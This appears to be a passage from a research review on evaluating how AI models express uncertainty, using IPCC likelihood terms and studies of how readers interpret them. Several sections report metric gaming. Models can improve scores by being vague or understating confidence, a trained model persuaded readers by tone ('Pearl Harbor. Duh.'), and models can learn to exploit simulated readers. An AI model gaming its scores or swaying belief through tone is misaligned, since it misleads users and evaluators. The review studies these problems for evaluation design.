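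LACIE would need changes before it could help with IPCC findings, because its listener's yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to separate "very likely" from "virtually certain". A single confidence target has the same problem.

### Measuring an audience's surprise

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities and also accounts for disagreement among readers. It describes an audience's beliefs about a claim with a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average belief is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β means readers agree more closely.

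When the truth comes out, the evaluator adds 1 to α if the claim was right or to β if it was wrong, and measures how much the curve has changed. Their score, Faithfulness Divergence, is

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated curve ‖ original curve),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lower is better. A wrong claim that readers firmly and unanimously believed gets the worst score.

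Yeh and colleagues warn that FD is a diagnostic tool and not a proper scoring rule or a training objective. A calculation for claims that are true 90% of the time shows why this matters:

| Readers' average belief | Standard deviation among readers | FD if true | FD if false | Average FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 points | 0.05 | 4.10 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 12 points | 0.05 | 3.16 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 9 points | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.29 |

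The audience in the first row agrees on the right belief but gets the worst average score. A model could improve its score by being vague, so that readers disagree, or by understating its confidence. When readers agree closely, the average belief that scores best has odds equal to the square root of the true odds. For a claim with true odds of 9 to 1, that is 3 to 1, or 75%.

They also built a method that rewrites a model's answers. It estimates how sure an audience would be, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, looks up hedging phrases that match the corrected figure, and has a language model add them to the answer. This reduced FD by up to 66% and calibration error by up to 58%. But the audience was three small language models that had earlier rated the hedging phrases. The rewritten answers therefore suited the models that had helped choose their wording, and nobody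 tested the answers on people.

### What people believe after reading AI answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's beliefs. Their 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also estimated each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities.

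Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from the explanations. On multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

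In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length. Participants were less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure", so they did respond to hedges. Longer explanations also made them more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words, the short version 34, and the version with no explanation about nine. The extra text didn't help people spot errors. They ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to be meaningful.

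Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

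An evaluator who scores decisions could therefore conclude that honest hedging is useless, even though it failed to help because participants had no better source to consult. A planner who can hire an oceanographer has more use for a warning. Decisions are also a coarse measure of belief. A city that opens cooling centres whenever it is at least 60% sure of worse heat will open them at both 75% and 95%.

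In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The study had 45 participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and each participant did half of the task in English. The table shows how often they relied on strongly worded replies, and how often strongly worded replies from GPT-4o were wrong on a separate set of exam questions.

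| Language | Relied on strongly worded replies | GPT-4o's strongly worded replies that were wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates how often a person would rely on a strongly worded reply that was wrong. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different questions, and it assumes that people rely on right and wrong replies equally often.

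GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, so the extra hedging protected Japanese readers less than the wording suggests. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. If so, a model that drops "medium confidence" from the Atlantic finding may mislead readers more than one that adds "definitely".

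### When the experts' words produce the wrong belief

Suppose the experts call the half-degree finding on hot extremes "very likely", and by this they mean a probability of about 95%. Lay readers often take the phrase to mean much less, say 75%. A model that repeats it has then reported the experts correctly but left its reader 20 points short. To produce a belief of 95%, it would have to use stronger words than the experts did. The beliefs in this table are invented for illustration:

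| What the model says | What the reader believes | Squared distance from 95% | Correct by the IPCC's definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 75% | 0.04 | Yes |
| "Virtually certain" | 93% | 0.0004 | No |
| "Very likely, meaning at least a 90% chance" | 90% | 0.0025 | Yes |

If answers are scored only on what the reader comes to believe, "virtually certain" is the best one. But if the model attributes that phrase to the IPCC, the answer is false and would mislead a climate scientist who knows the scale. A model that says "virtually certain" for 95% also has no stronger phrase for findings that the IPCC does call virtually certain, and readers who notice the inflation will start to discount that phrase too.

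Readers may also have a good reason to discount an answer. Suppose a reader knows exactly what "very likely" means, but thinks the model has only an 80% chance of reporting the IPCC correctly and would otherwise put the claim at 50%. That reader should end up at 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, and the nine-point shortfall is reasonable caution about the model. Explaining an unfamiliar term only corrects a misunderstanding, but using stronger language to close this gap would override the reader's judgement. A score based on the reader's final belief doesn't distinguish between the two.

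For likelihood terms, the model can mostly avoid this problem by giving the number beside the word, as in the last row of the table. The IPCC defines the terms by these numbers, so adding them doesn't change the claim, and expert and lay readers can use the same sentence. The invented figure of 90% is slightly low because some readers will treat "at least 90%" as "90%", but that small error is much better than misreporting the experts.

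Numbers can also mislead readers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people communicate uncertainty, points out that a figure can imply precision the speaker doesn't have, and that people with weak number skills may misread it. Listeners tend to treat round numbers as approximate, so "about 95%" is safer than "94.7%". The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec discourages percentages unless the user asks for them.

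The reply fails altogether for the Atlantic finding, because "medium confidence" has no number. The model can instead explain that this is the middle of five levels and describes the strength of the evidence, not the odds of a collapse. An evaluator could test that explanation by giving one group the model's answer and another group the IPCC's own statement with its scale explained, then comparing how sure the two groups are of the finding. This avoids inventing a probability for the finding, but it assumes that the second group understood what the IPCC meant.

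### Readers who differ

Readers' average belief can match the experts' confidence even when every reader is far from it. If the experts put a claim at 75%, and half of the readers come away 100% sure and the other half 50% sure, the average belief is 75%, but every reader is off by 25 points. Evaluators should therefore score each reader and then average the scores. In this example, the average squared distance is 0.0625, which equals the variance among readers. Averaging the beliefs first would give a distance of zero.

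The subject also affects how readers interpret a probability word. Ulmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. The same word might therefore lead readers to assign a higher probability to the collapse of an ocean current than to slightly warmer nights.

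A model could adapt its wording to each reader, but then two colleagues might get different descriptions of the same finding and conclude that the evidence had changed. Readers also can't easily learn what a particular model means by each phrase. Liu and Cohan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that the confidence behind a given phrase shifts from task to task within the same model. Explaining a fixed scale in every answer seems more practical than tailoring the words to each reader.

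Human tests are expensive. If readers' beliefs about an answer have a standard deviation of 25 points, it takes roughly 390 readers per version to detect a five-point difference between two wordings reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). That is why all three training methods above rely on simulated readers. Their record is mixed:

- The simulated audience used by Yeh and colleagues had a correlation of 0.845 with human ratings of how confident a sentence sounds. But a high correlation is possible even if every simulated rating is ten points too high.
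- In the study by Band and colleagues, people's readings of the calibrated model's confidence had a correlation of 0.89 with each other but only 0.63 with those of Claude 2, the simulated reader.
- LACIE's simulated listener accepted far fewer right answers after training, with the share falling from 76% to 55%. The human judges' share hardly fell at all, from 84% to 81%.

During training, a model can also learn to exploit a simulated reader's quirks. Band and colleagues added a training penalty to limit this. A simulated reader is useful for comparing many drafts cheaply, but the final score should come from people who resemble the intended audience and didn't take part in the training.

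### The risk of rewarding persuasion

A score based on what the reader believes rewards whatever changes that belief. After LACIE training, Mistral-7B correctly said that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December, claimed 100% confidence, and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model often stressed how easy or obvious a question was, and worry that users may find this annoying. Worse, calling a question obvious gives the reader no evidence. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model whose readers are not confident enough could also raise their confidence by writing more.

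Comparing the reader's beliefs with a sound reference limits the damage. The model loses marks if the reader ends up more confident than the truth or the expert rating supports, so a proper score gives it no incentive to persuade people of claims it rates as false. But the model gets the same mark whether a reader reaches 95% because of an authoritative tone or by understanding the evidence, and only a reader who understood the evidence can tell when new evidence should change the conclusion. A model that has learned to adjust beliefs through tone could also do so on questions where nobody checks the result.

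Evaluators can reduce this risk by asking readers two questions: "According to this answer, how sure are the experts?" and "How likely do you think it is?" The first tests whether the answer communicated the rating, and responses to it depend less on readers' trust in the model or their prior views about climate change. It also works for confidence levels, because readers can choose one of the five and evaluators can score that choice with the ranked probability score. The second measures belief, and evaluators would do better to report it separately than to use it as a training reward.

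An evaluator can measure how much of the belief comes from style by giving a control group the same claims and evidence in a short, neutral version. If the original leaves people much more confident than the neutral version does, but no better at answering the first question, the extra confidence comes from the original's tone or length.

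## How readers and models turn uncertainty words into numbers

To compare "very likely" with a probability, a grader has to convert the phrase into a number. The IPCC publishes a scale for this, but the public uses the same words more loosely, and a language model may assign them different numbers. A model that repeats an IPCC phrase exactly can therefore get a perfect score on the IPCC's scale but be graded as far too cautious if the phrase is converted using the public's interpretation.

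### What lay readers take the words to mean

The mismatch showed up soon after the IPCC adopted a fixed scale in 2001. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four questionnaires. Half played a weather forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 10% and must pick one of seven IPCC terms for it. The other half played a viewer who hears that the event is "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and must pick a probability range. The event was either a hurricane hitting Boston or early snow flurries.

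The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane than for the flurries, although the probability was the same. The viewers assigned a lower probability to the hurricane, most often 1–10%, than to the flurries, most often 10–33%. In ordinary conversation these habits roughly cancel, because speakers exaggerate dangers and listeners discount what they hear. IPCC authors have to use the same words for the same probability, whether the event is a disaster or a nuisance, but readers who don't know that will keep discounting the dangers.

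The errors don't cancel out. In Patt and Schrag's example, a hurricane with a 10% chance of doing $10 million of damage has an expected cost of $1 million, and people who take the chance to be 5% will prepare for half of that. Overestimating the chance of flurries adds only $500 to the expected cost of a $10,000 nuisance. The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because each version went to only about 38 students and the phrase straddled the 10% boundary, making both common readings defensible.

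Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community what probability the IPCC's writers had in mind in each of 13 sentences. Some volunteers read the sentences as written, some could also look up the IPCC's definitions of the uncertainty terms, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term. The table gives the median readings, with the first two groups combined.

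| Term | IPCC meaning | Median without printed range | Median with printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers' median estimate for "very likely" was only a little lower than the IPCC's definition, but estimates varied widely, and a quarter of readers took it to mean less than 70%. The median for "very unlikely" was much further off. It was the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely".

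Awkward sentences might explain part of that, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, which counts against this explanation. One awkward sentence said it was very unlikely that hot extremes "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who missed the second negative would have given a high number.

That experiment took its sentences from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment of 2007, and two of them are earlier versions of the findings used as examples here. One said that hot extremes would very likely continue to become more frequent. The loose summary that misrepresents the current assessment uses almost the same words, so it more likely comes from the Fourth Assessment than the Fifth. The other said that the overturning circulation was "very unlikely" to undergo a large abrupt transition this century. The Sixth Assessment expresses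 only medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse, so a model that answers "very unlikely" today may be repeating an old report.

### The 24-country study

Budescu's group repeated the work with a nationally representative American sample in 2012 and a much larger international one in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, summarises the international study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Fordham University, where Budescu works, says the study covered 24 countries.

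Participants read eight IPCC sentences, two for each of four terms, and gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the intended probability. One randomly chosen group saw the sentences as the IPCC printed them and had access to its table of definitions. The other group saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The next table shows how many best estimates fell within the IPCC's range. The last column gives the share expected if people picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

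| Term | Words alone | Words with ranges | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Average | 27% | 40% | 22% |

In every sample, people read the sentences as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, the vast majority took the "very likely" sentence about hot extremes to mean around 70%. An article in Mother Jones magazine, *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), gives average readings of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". It credits these figures to Budescu's research without naming the study.

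Printing the range roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms. It also narrowed the span of values people gave each term and brought readings in different languages closer together. This pattern held across all the samples, which is good evidence for the practice. Printing the range also worked much better than relying on a separate table, which the words-alone group already had.

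Even so, 63% of the people who saw "greater than 90%" on the screen gave a best estimate outside that range. Few of them can have misunderstood the number. Some probably weren't paying attention, and others may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'. If a model prints the range beside the word, most readers will understand the term, but some may still not adopt the figure.

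The shares also show only whether an estimate fell inside the range, so a reader who took "very likely" to mean 89% counts as wrong, just like one who took it to mean 30%. The middle terms are easier to get right because their ranges are more than three times as wide as those for the extreme terms. After accounting for how often random numbers would fall inside each range, people did no better on "likely" than on "very likely".

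People's interpretations of uncertainty words also differ from country to country. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' and varied more. An evaluator who tests a model in several languages can't assume that one set of public interpretations fits them all.

### Belief, severity and negative wording

People's existing beliefs about an event affect how they interpret words for its likelihood. Patt and Schrag cite research in which people took a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Exact numbers don't fully prevent this effect. In another experiment they describe, people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta chose more certain words for this risk than those who thought it was Honolulu,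 and later remembered a higher number.

With climate findings, the relevant beliefs are often political. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's attitudes to climate change and their readings, but its volunteers came from one university community. The later American study did find a link, and Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that interpretations varied with ideology, environmental attitudes and party. The public's average reading may therefore fit neither people who worry about climate change nor people who doubt it.

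The effect of severity is harder to predict than the hurricane experiment suggests. Patt and Schrag also describe a study in which people interpreted a doctor's statement about the chance of various illnesses. When they knew that the illnesses were equally common, they read the same words as a higher probability for more serious conditions, but their estimates fell again once the illness became life-threatening. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would be a disaster, so readers might discount a warning about it, but the general pull towards 50% would raise their estimates of an improbable event. The only way to find the net effect is to ask readers.

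Negative wording causes a different problem, which a word-to-number dictionary can't detect. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants to compare phrases such as "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small possibility". In one of them, 481 British residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The two phrases suggested similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%, but differed in other ways:

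- Asked to complete a sentence with a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% for "a small possibility".
- When a scientist in an imagined discussion used the word "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".
- Shown a graph of sea-level projections, 60% matched "unlikely" with a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

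Another experiment attributed the projections to the IPCC. Participants again thought more scientists would agree with an outcome described as having a "small probability" than with one described as "unlikely", and they expected as much agreement with a plain "10–33%" as with the positive phrase. The wording did not affect how concerned they were.

A grader who converts phrases to numbers would give "unlikely" and "a small possibility" almost the same mark. But people judged scientists' agreement and the strength of the evidence partly from the choice of phrase, and an IPCC confidence level is based on both. For example, when Carbon Brief rendered medium confidence in the Atlantic finding as "unlikely", it may also have made the science sound more disputed than it is.

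Very little research has examined how lay readers understand "medium confidence". Budescu, Ho and Juanchich all studied likelihood terms, and their results don't carry over to confidence levels, which have no correct probability to compare a reader's answer with. Many people may well take "medium confidence" to mean a 50% chance, but that is a guess. Instead of asking readers for a probability, researchers would do better to use two questions from Juanchich and colleagues: how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a statement, and how solid the evidence for it is. If the answers to both rose steadily from "low confidence" to "very high confidence", that would suggest readers at least understand the order of the levels.

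### Redrawing the ranges to fit the readers

If readers don't learn the IPCC's definitions, it could change them to match how readers already understand the terms. Ho and colleagues worked out what the new ranges would be, using the American sample from the international study. For each term, between 331 and 352 people had given the lowest, best and highest probability they associated with it when it was shown outside a sentence. The researchers then set the boundaries of the ranges in two ways.

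One method used only the best estimates and put the boundary between neighbouring terms where their distributions crossed. The other also used the lowest and highest values. For each person, it scored how well every probability fitted a term. The score rose from 0 at the person's lowest value to 1 at their best estimate, then fell to 0 at their highest. The method then averaged these scores across people and assigned each probability to the term that fitted it best.

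| Term | IPCC range | From best estimates | From degree of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues tested the new ranges on British and Australian participants, who had read the terms in IPCC sentences. Budescu reports that about 40% of the participants' readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's. These figures are approximate. The text of Ho and colleagues' article gives 40% and 43% for the two methods, while its table gives values between 41% and 50%.

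Wider ranges alone don't explain the gain. Random numbers would fall within the IPCC's four ranges 22% of the time on average, and within either set of new ranges 25% of the time. But more than half of the readings still fell outside the new ranges, because no single set of boundaries can suit people who disagree with each other.

The new ranges would also create problems for the IPCC. Under the degree-of-fit method, an event with a 45% chance would count as "likely" even though it probably won't happen. "Very likely" would cover everything from 75% upwards, unless the IPCC kept "virtually certain" for the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues derived boundaries for only four of the seven terms, and they acknowledge that the ranges depend on how many terms the scale has. The same phrase would mean different things in old and new reports, so anyone who built a test from several assessments would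 need a separate set of ranges for each.

Budescu's 2016 advice to the IPCC was more moderate than the table. He recommended keeping all seven terms, moving their boundaries towards ordinary usage, removing the overlaps, and printing a range every time. IPCC authors could narrow the range when they knew more, as in "likely (65%–75%)". The 2009 experiment suggests that readers' values would then span a narrower range too. When the printed range for "very likely" was five points wide, readers' lowest and highest values were 11 points apart, compared with 23 for the IPCC's usual range.

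Removing the overlaps would partly restore the IPCC's 2001 scale, on which "likely" meant 66–90% and "very likely" meant 90–99%. The IPCC has not taken this advice, and its Sixth Assessment kept the overlapping ranges.

Other expert bodies also define uncertainty words, and their definitions differ from the IPCC's. Ho and colleagues compared the definitions used by intelligence analysts in the United States and Britain. The US National Intelligence Council defined "very likely" as 80–95%, while Britain's Defence Intelligence defined it as 75–85%. When 27 British analysts gave their own numerical interpretations, most terms fitted the American definitions better than the British ones. A model was presumably trained on reports from all of these bodies, so it may not use "very likely" as the IPCC does.

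### The numbers that models attach to words

Researchers who study how models use uncertainty words usually compare that use with the probabilities people assign to the words out of context. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several older studies and gets 85% for "very likely" and 12% for "very unlikely". *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) uses medians from a survey, including 90% for "highly likely", 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely".

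These values are a poor guide to how people read climate reports. The pooled figure for "very unlikely" is close to the IPCC's limit of 10%, but people who read the phrase in the IPCC's own sentences gave a median estimate of 33%. A grader who used values from the general literature would miss most of the misunderstanding that Budescu found.

Models seem to have learned roughly what people mean by these words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports earlier work in which models gave broadly similar numbers to people's. Prior beliefs about the statement distorted both, but the effect was substantially larger in models. This could bias a model used as a grader. If it is already sure that warming brings more heatwaves, it could read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about heatwaves than in one about something it doubts. An evaluator can reduce the risk by replacing the claim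 with a neutral placeholder, so that the grader sees only "it is likely that X". The LACIE researchers hid answers from their simulated listener for much the same reason.

Most chatbot answers don't use a fixed scale, so graders also need numbers for phrases such as "if I recall correctly". Tao, Yeh and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Four leading models of the time wrote answers to 200 trivia questions at five levels of confidence. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

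The researchers identified workers who had followed the instructions, calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each level, and discarded all ratings, from any worker, that were more than one standard deviation from the average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then dropped every sentence with fewer than three remaining ratings, which left 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences. The filter must have removed a lot of careless work, but it also removed honest disagreement, so the final averages make readers look more alike than they are. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

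Only 64 of the remaining sentences came from the high-confidence level, where a grader would have to distinguish "very likely" from "virtually certain", so the dataset is much more useful for moderate hedges.

Tao and colleagues also measured how closely automated graders matched the human averages. GPT-5, when asked directly for a number, had a mean squared error of 183, or a typical error of about 13.5 points. The typical error was about 17 points with the decisiveness prompt that Yona, Aharoni and Geva had used to study faithful expression. A small model trained on human ratings did best, with a typical error of about 7 points, and cost almost nothing to run. A trained model looks like the better choice for routine grading of ordinary prose, as long as someone first checks it on scientific answers.

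### Choosing a word for a known probability

A model that answers questions has to work in the other direction, from a probability to a word. In July 2026, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil) tested this with nine models, most of them small. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, drawn from a known distribution, and the model had to describe the likelihood with one of the IPCC's seven standard terms. The distributions had ten centres, from 5% to 95%, and ten spreads. The prompts presented the estimates as predictions about six subjects, including floods, cancer and restaurants.

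Their main measure, which they call calibration, checks whether a model uses stronger terms for higher probabilities, and deducts marks if the model never uses some of the terms. This differs from the usual meaning of calibration, because a model could get a perfect score while using every term for the wrong range, as long as the order was right. GPT-5.4, the only leading model in the test, scored 0.96 out of 1. The next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.18.

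A separate check compared each model's choices with the midpoints of published ranges for the terms, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and seven of the other eight models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to choose terms that were too strong.

GPT-5.4's result is better than it sounds, because midpoints are a crude reference. For example, the correct IPCC term for a probability of 65% is "about as likely as not", which has a midpoint of about 50%, so choosing it counts as a 15-point error. Over the ten centres in the test, a model that followed the IPCC's definitions perfectly would be off by 6 points on average, so GPT-5.4 was close to the best possible score.

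The weaker models had more trouble with words than with arithmetic. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test with the centre and spread of each distribution stated in the prompt, no model improved.

The models also had to say how uncertain each prediction was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". None scored above 0.40 for ordering these terms correctly, and most kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The design may have made them look worse than they are, because even the widest distributions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" hardly fit any of them, but models lost marks for not using it. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers ranked the distributions by variance instead.

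These results show that a leading model can apply the IPCC's likelihood scale when the prompt lists the terms, but not what probability "very likely" represents when the same model uses it in ordinary conversation, without instructions to use that scale.

### One answer under several dictionaries

Suppose a user asks about the half-degree finding on hot extremes, and the model calls it "very likely", as the IPCC does. The grader takes the IPCC's phrase to mean 95%, the midpoint of its range. The table shows the penalty, measured as squared distance from 95%, when the grader uses different dictionaries to convert the model's words into a number.

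| Source of the reading | "Very likely" as a number | IPCC term for that number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC definition, midpoint | 95% | Very likely | 0 |
| Budescu and colleagues, range printed | 90% | Very likely | 0.0025 |
| US intelligence definition, midpoint | 87.5% | Likely | 0.0056 |
| Budescu and colleagues, no range printed | 86% | Likely | 0.0081 |
| Pooled readings out of context | 85% | Likely | 0.01 |
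| British intelligence definition, midpoint | 80% | Likely | 0.0225 |
| Fordham University, typical reading in 24 countries | 70% | Likely | 0.0625 |
| Mother Jones, average reading | 62% | About as likely as not | 0.1089 |

The model gave the best possible answer on the IPCC's scale, yet its penalty in the last row is almost as large as the 0.1225 it would have received for saying 60%. In most of the other rows, the answer drops a category, to "likely".

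Using the public's dictionary for both the model and the IPCC would bring the penalty back to zero, but it would cause a worse error elsewhere. If the grader takes the IPCC's "very likely" to mean 70%, a model that correctly answers "about 95%" gets a penalty of 0.0625. The IPCC has defined its terms, so a grader should always use the IPCC's dictionary for the experts' side of the comparison.

The right way to convert a model's uncertainty words into numbers depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the model attributes the phrase to the IPCC, or the prompt asks for an IPCC term, the IPCC's definition applies. For phrases the IPCC doesn't define, such as "I'm fairly sure", the evaluator needs the numbers that people assign to them, preferably as a spread of values instead of a single average. To find out whether the model is reporting its own belief, the evaluator needs the number the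 model itself assigns to the phrase, and can ask for it in a follow-up question.

An unattributed "very likely" in a chat about the climate is the hardest case, because it could be the IPCC's term or everyday English. Suppose the model's confidence is 80%. The phrase overstates that confidence by at least 10 points under the IPCC's definition, but reports it accurately under the British intelligence definition. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 70% will come away less confident than the model. An evaluator who can't tell which meaning applies should calculate the mark both ways and publish both, or change the prompt to require a number beside the word.

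## How sound expert ratings are as an answer key

Converting words into numbers correctly doesn't help if the rating in the answer key is unreliable. Different experts might have rated the same evidence differently, the ratings might tend to be too cautious or too confident, or newer research might have made them outdated.

### Do IPCC authors agree on what the terms mean?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of IPCC report authors, described in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022). In 2018, the researchers contacted experts working on the Sixth Assessment and its special reports. 346 people followed the survey link. They could skip questions, and between 210 and 247 answered each question about confidence levels.

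These questions gave a combination of evidence and agreement, such as "robust evidence, low agreement", and asked for a confidence level. The experts gave higher levels when evidence was stronger and when agreement was higher, as the IPCC's guidance intends, but evidence had a slightly larger effect. Kause and colleagues suggest this may be because the guidance explains how to judge evidence in more detail than how to judge agreement. When evidence was robust, 3% of experts declined to give a level if agreement was high, compared with 14% if it was low.

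The survey then asked experts for the probability range that best represents "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. Every expert saw each pairing once on its own and once in a sentence from an IPCC report. The researchers counted an answer as accurate only if it lay entirely within the IPCC's range for that term.

| Phrase | IPCC range | Experts' ranges that fitted |
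|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Among experts who identified with a single discipline, 29% got none of the eight questions right and 5% got all of them right.

These results are less alarming than they look. Scoring was strict, so an expert who took "likely" to mean 60–90% was marked wrong. The drop from 50% to 18% also has a reasonable explanation. When the phrase included "medium confidence", experts gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They seem to have let their doubts about the evidence affect the probability. That is sensible for a single best estimate, although the guidance keeps the two scales separate. A model that answers "60–80%" for a finding rated "likely, medium confidence" may be doing the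 same thing. An evaluator who wants a clean test of likelihood terms should choose findings rated high confidence.

The survey also tested how individuals read the terms, but a published rating comes from a team that has discussed the evidence and answered reviewers. The survey may therefore overstate how inconsistent the published ratings are.

Whether a finding in an IPCC report is rated for likelihood or confidence can depend on who wrote it. Janzwood's 2020 study examined the published ratings in three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and ice, and drew on interviews with twelve authors and two members of the IPCC's Bureau, which oversees the reports. Most interviewees regarded a likelihood term as the result of a particular model or analysis, and confidence as the authors' judgement of the finding. But one said that "very confident" and "very likely" express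 similar levels of trust. A team working on glaciers had data that could have supported a likelihood term, but used "medium confidence" because its models were relatively simple. One member admitted that the team had not done this consistently.

Some of the inconsistency came from haste. Authors said they added ratings after writing most of the text and had little time to check them before deadlines. Janzwood interviewed only two people with experience of the physical-science working group, so the interviews are weaker evidence about that group, which produced both of the findings used as examples here.

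Janzwood also found patterns that matter to anyone building a test:

- Low ratings are fairly common in the chapters but almost disappear from the summaries for policymakers. A test drawn only from summaries would favour models that tend to answer "high".
- Authors often merge several claims from a chapter into one summary statement with a single rating. That rating doesn't necessarily apply to each of the original claims.
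- "Likely" sometimes appears in its everyday sense, without the italics that mark a formal rating. A program that collects every "likely" would add false entries to the answer key.

Even if every team followed the guidance, the ratings would still depend on which experts were chosen. The book chapter *Uncertainty* calls this "judgement uncertainty" and notes that the IPCC generally doesn't assess it. Kause's survey gives some idea of how much individuals differ, but a comparison of two teams rating the same literature would be more useful.

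### Policy findings and medicine's GRADE ratings

Ratings of climate policies may be harder to reproduce than ratings of physical findings. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) write that the guidance is difficult to apply and often leads to confidence statements based on expert judgement instead of a transparent, replicable process. Their co-authors include Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. They propose basing ratings of policy evidence on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a stated method, and recording how each conclusion follows from the evidence.

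A related proposal, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, is based on GRADE, a system from medicine that rates the certainty of evidence on four levels, from very low to high. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at "high" and observational evidence at "low". Reviewers then lower the rating for weaknesses in the studies, or raise it for strengths such as a very large effect.

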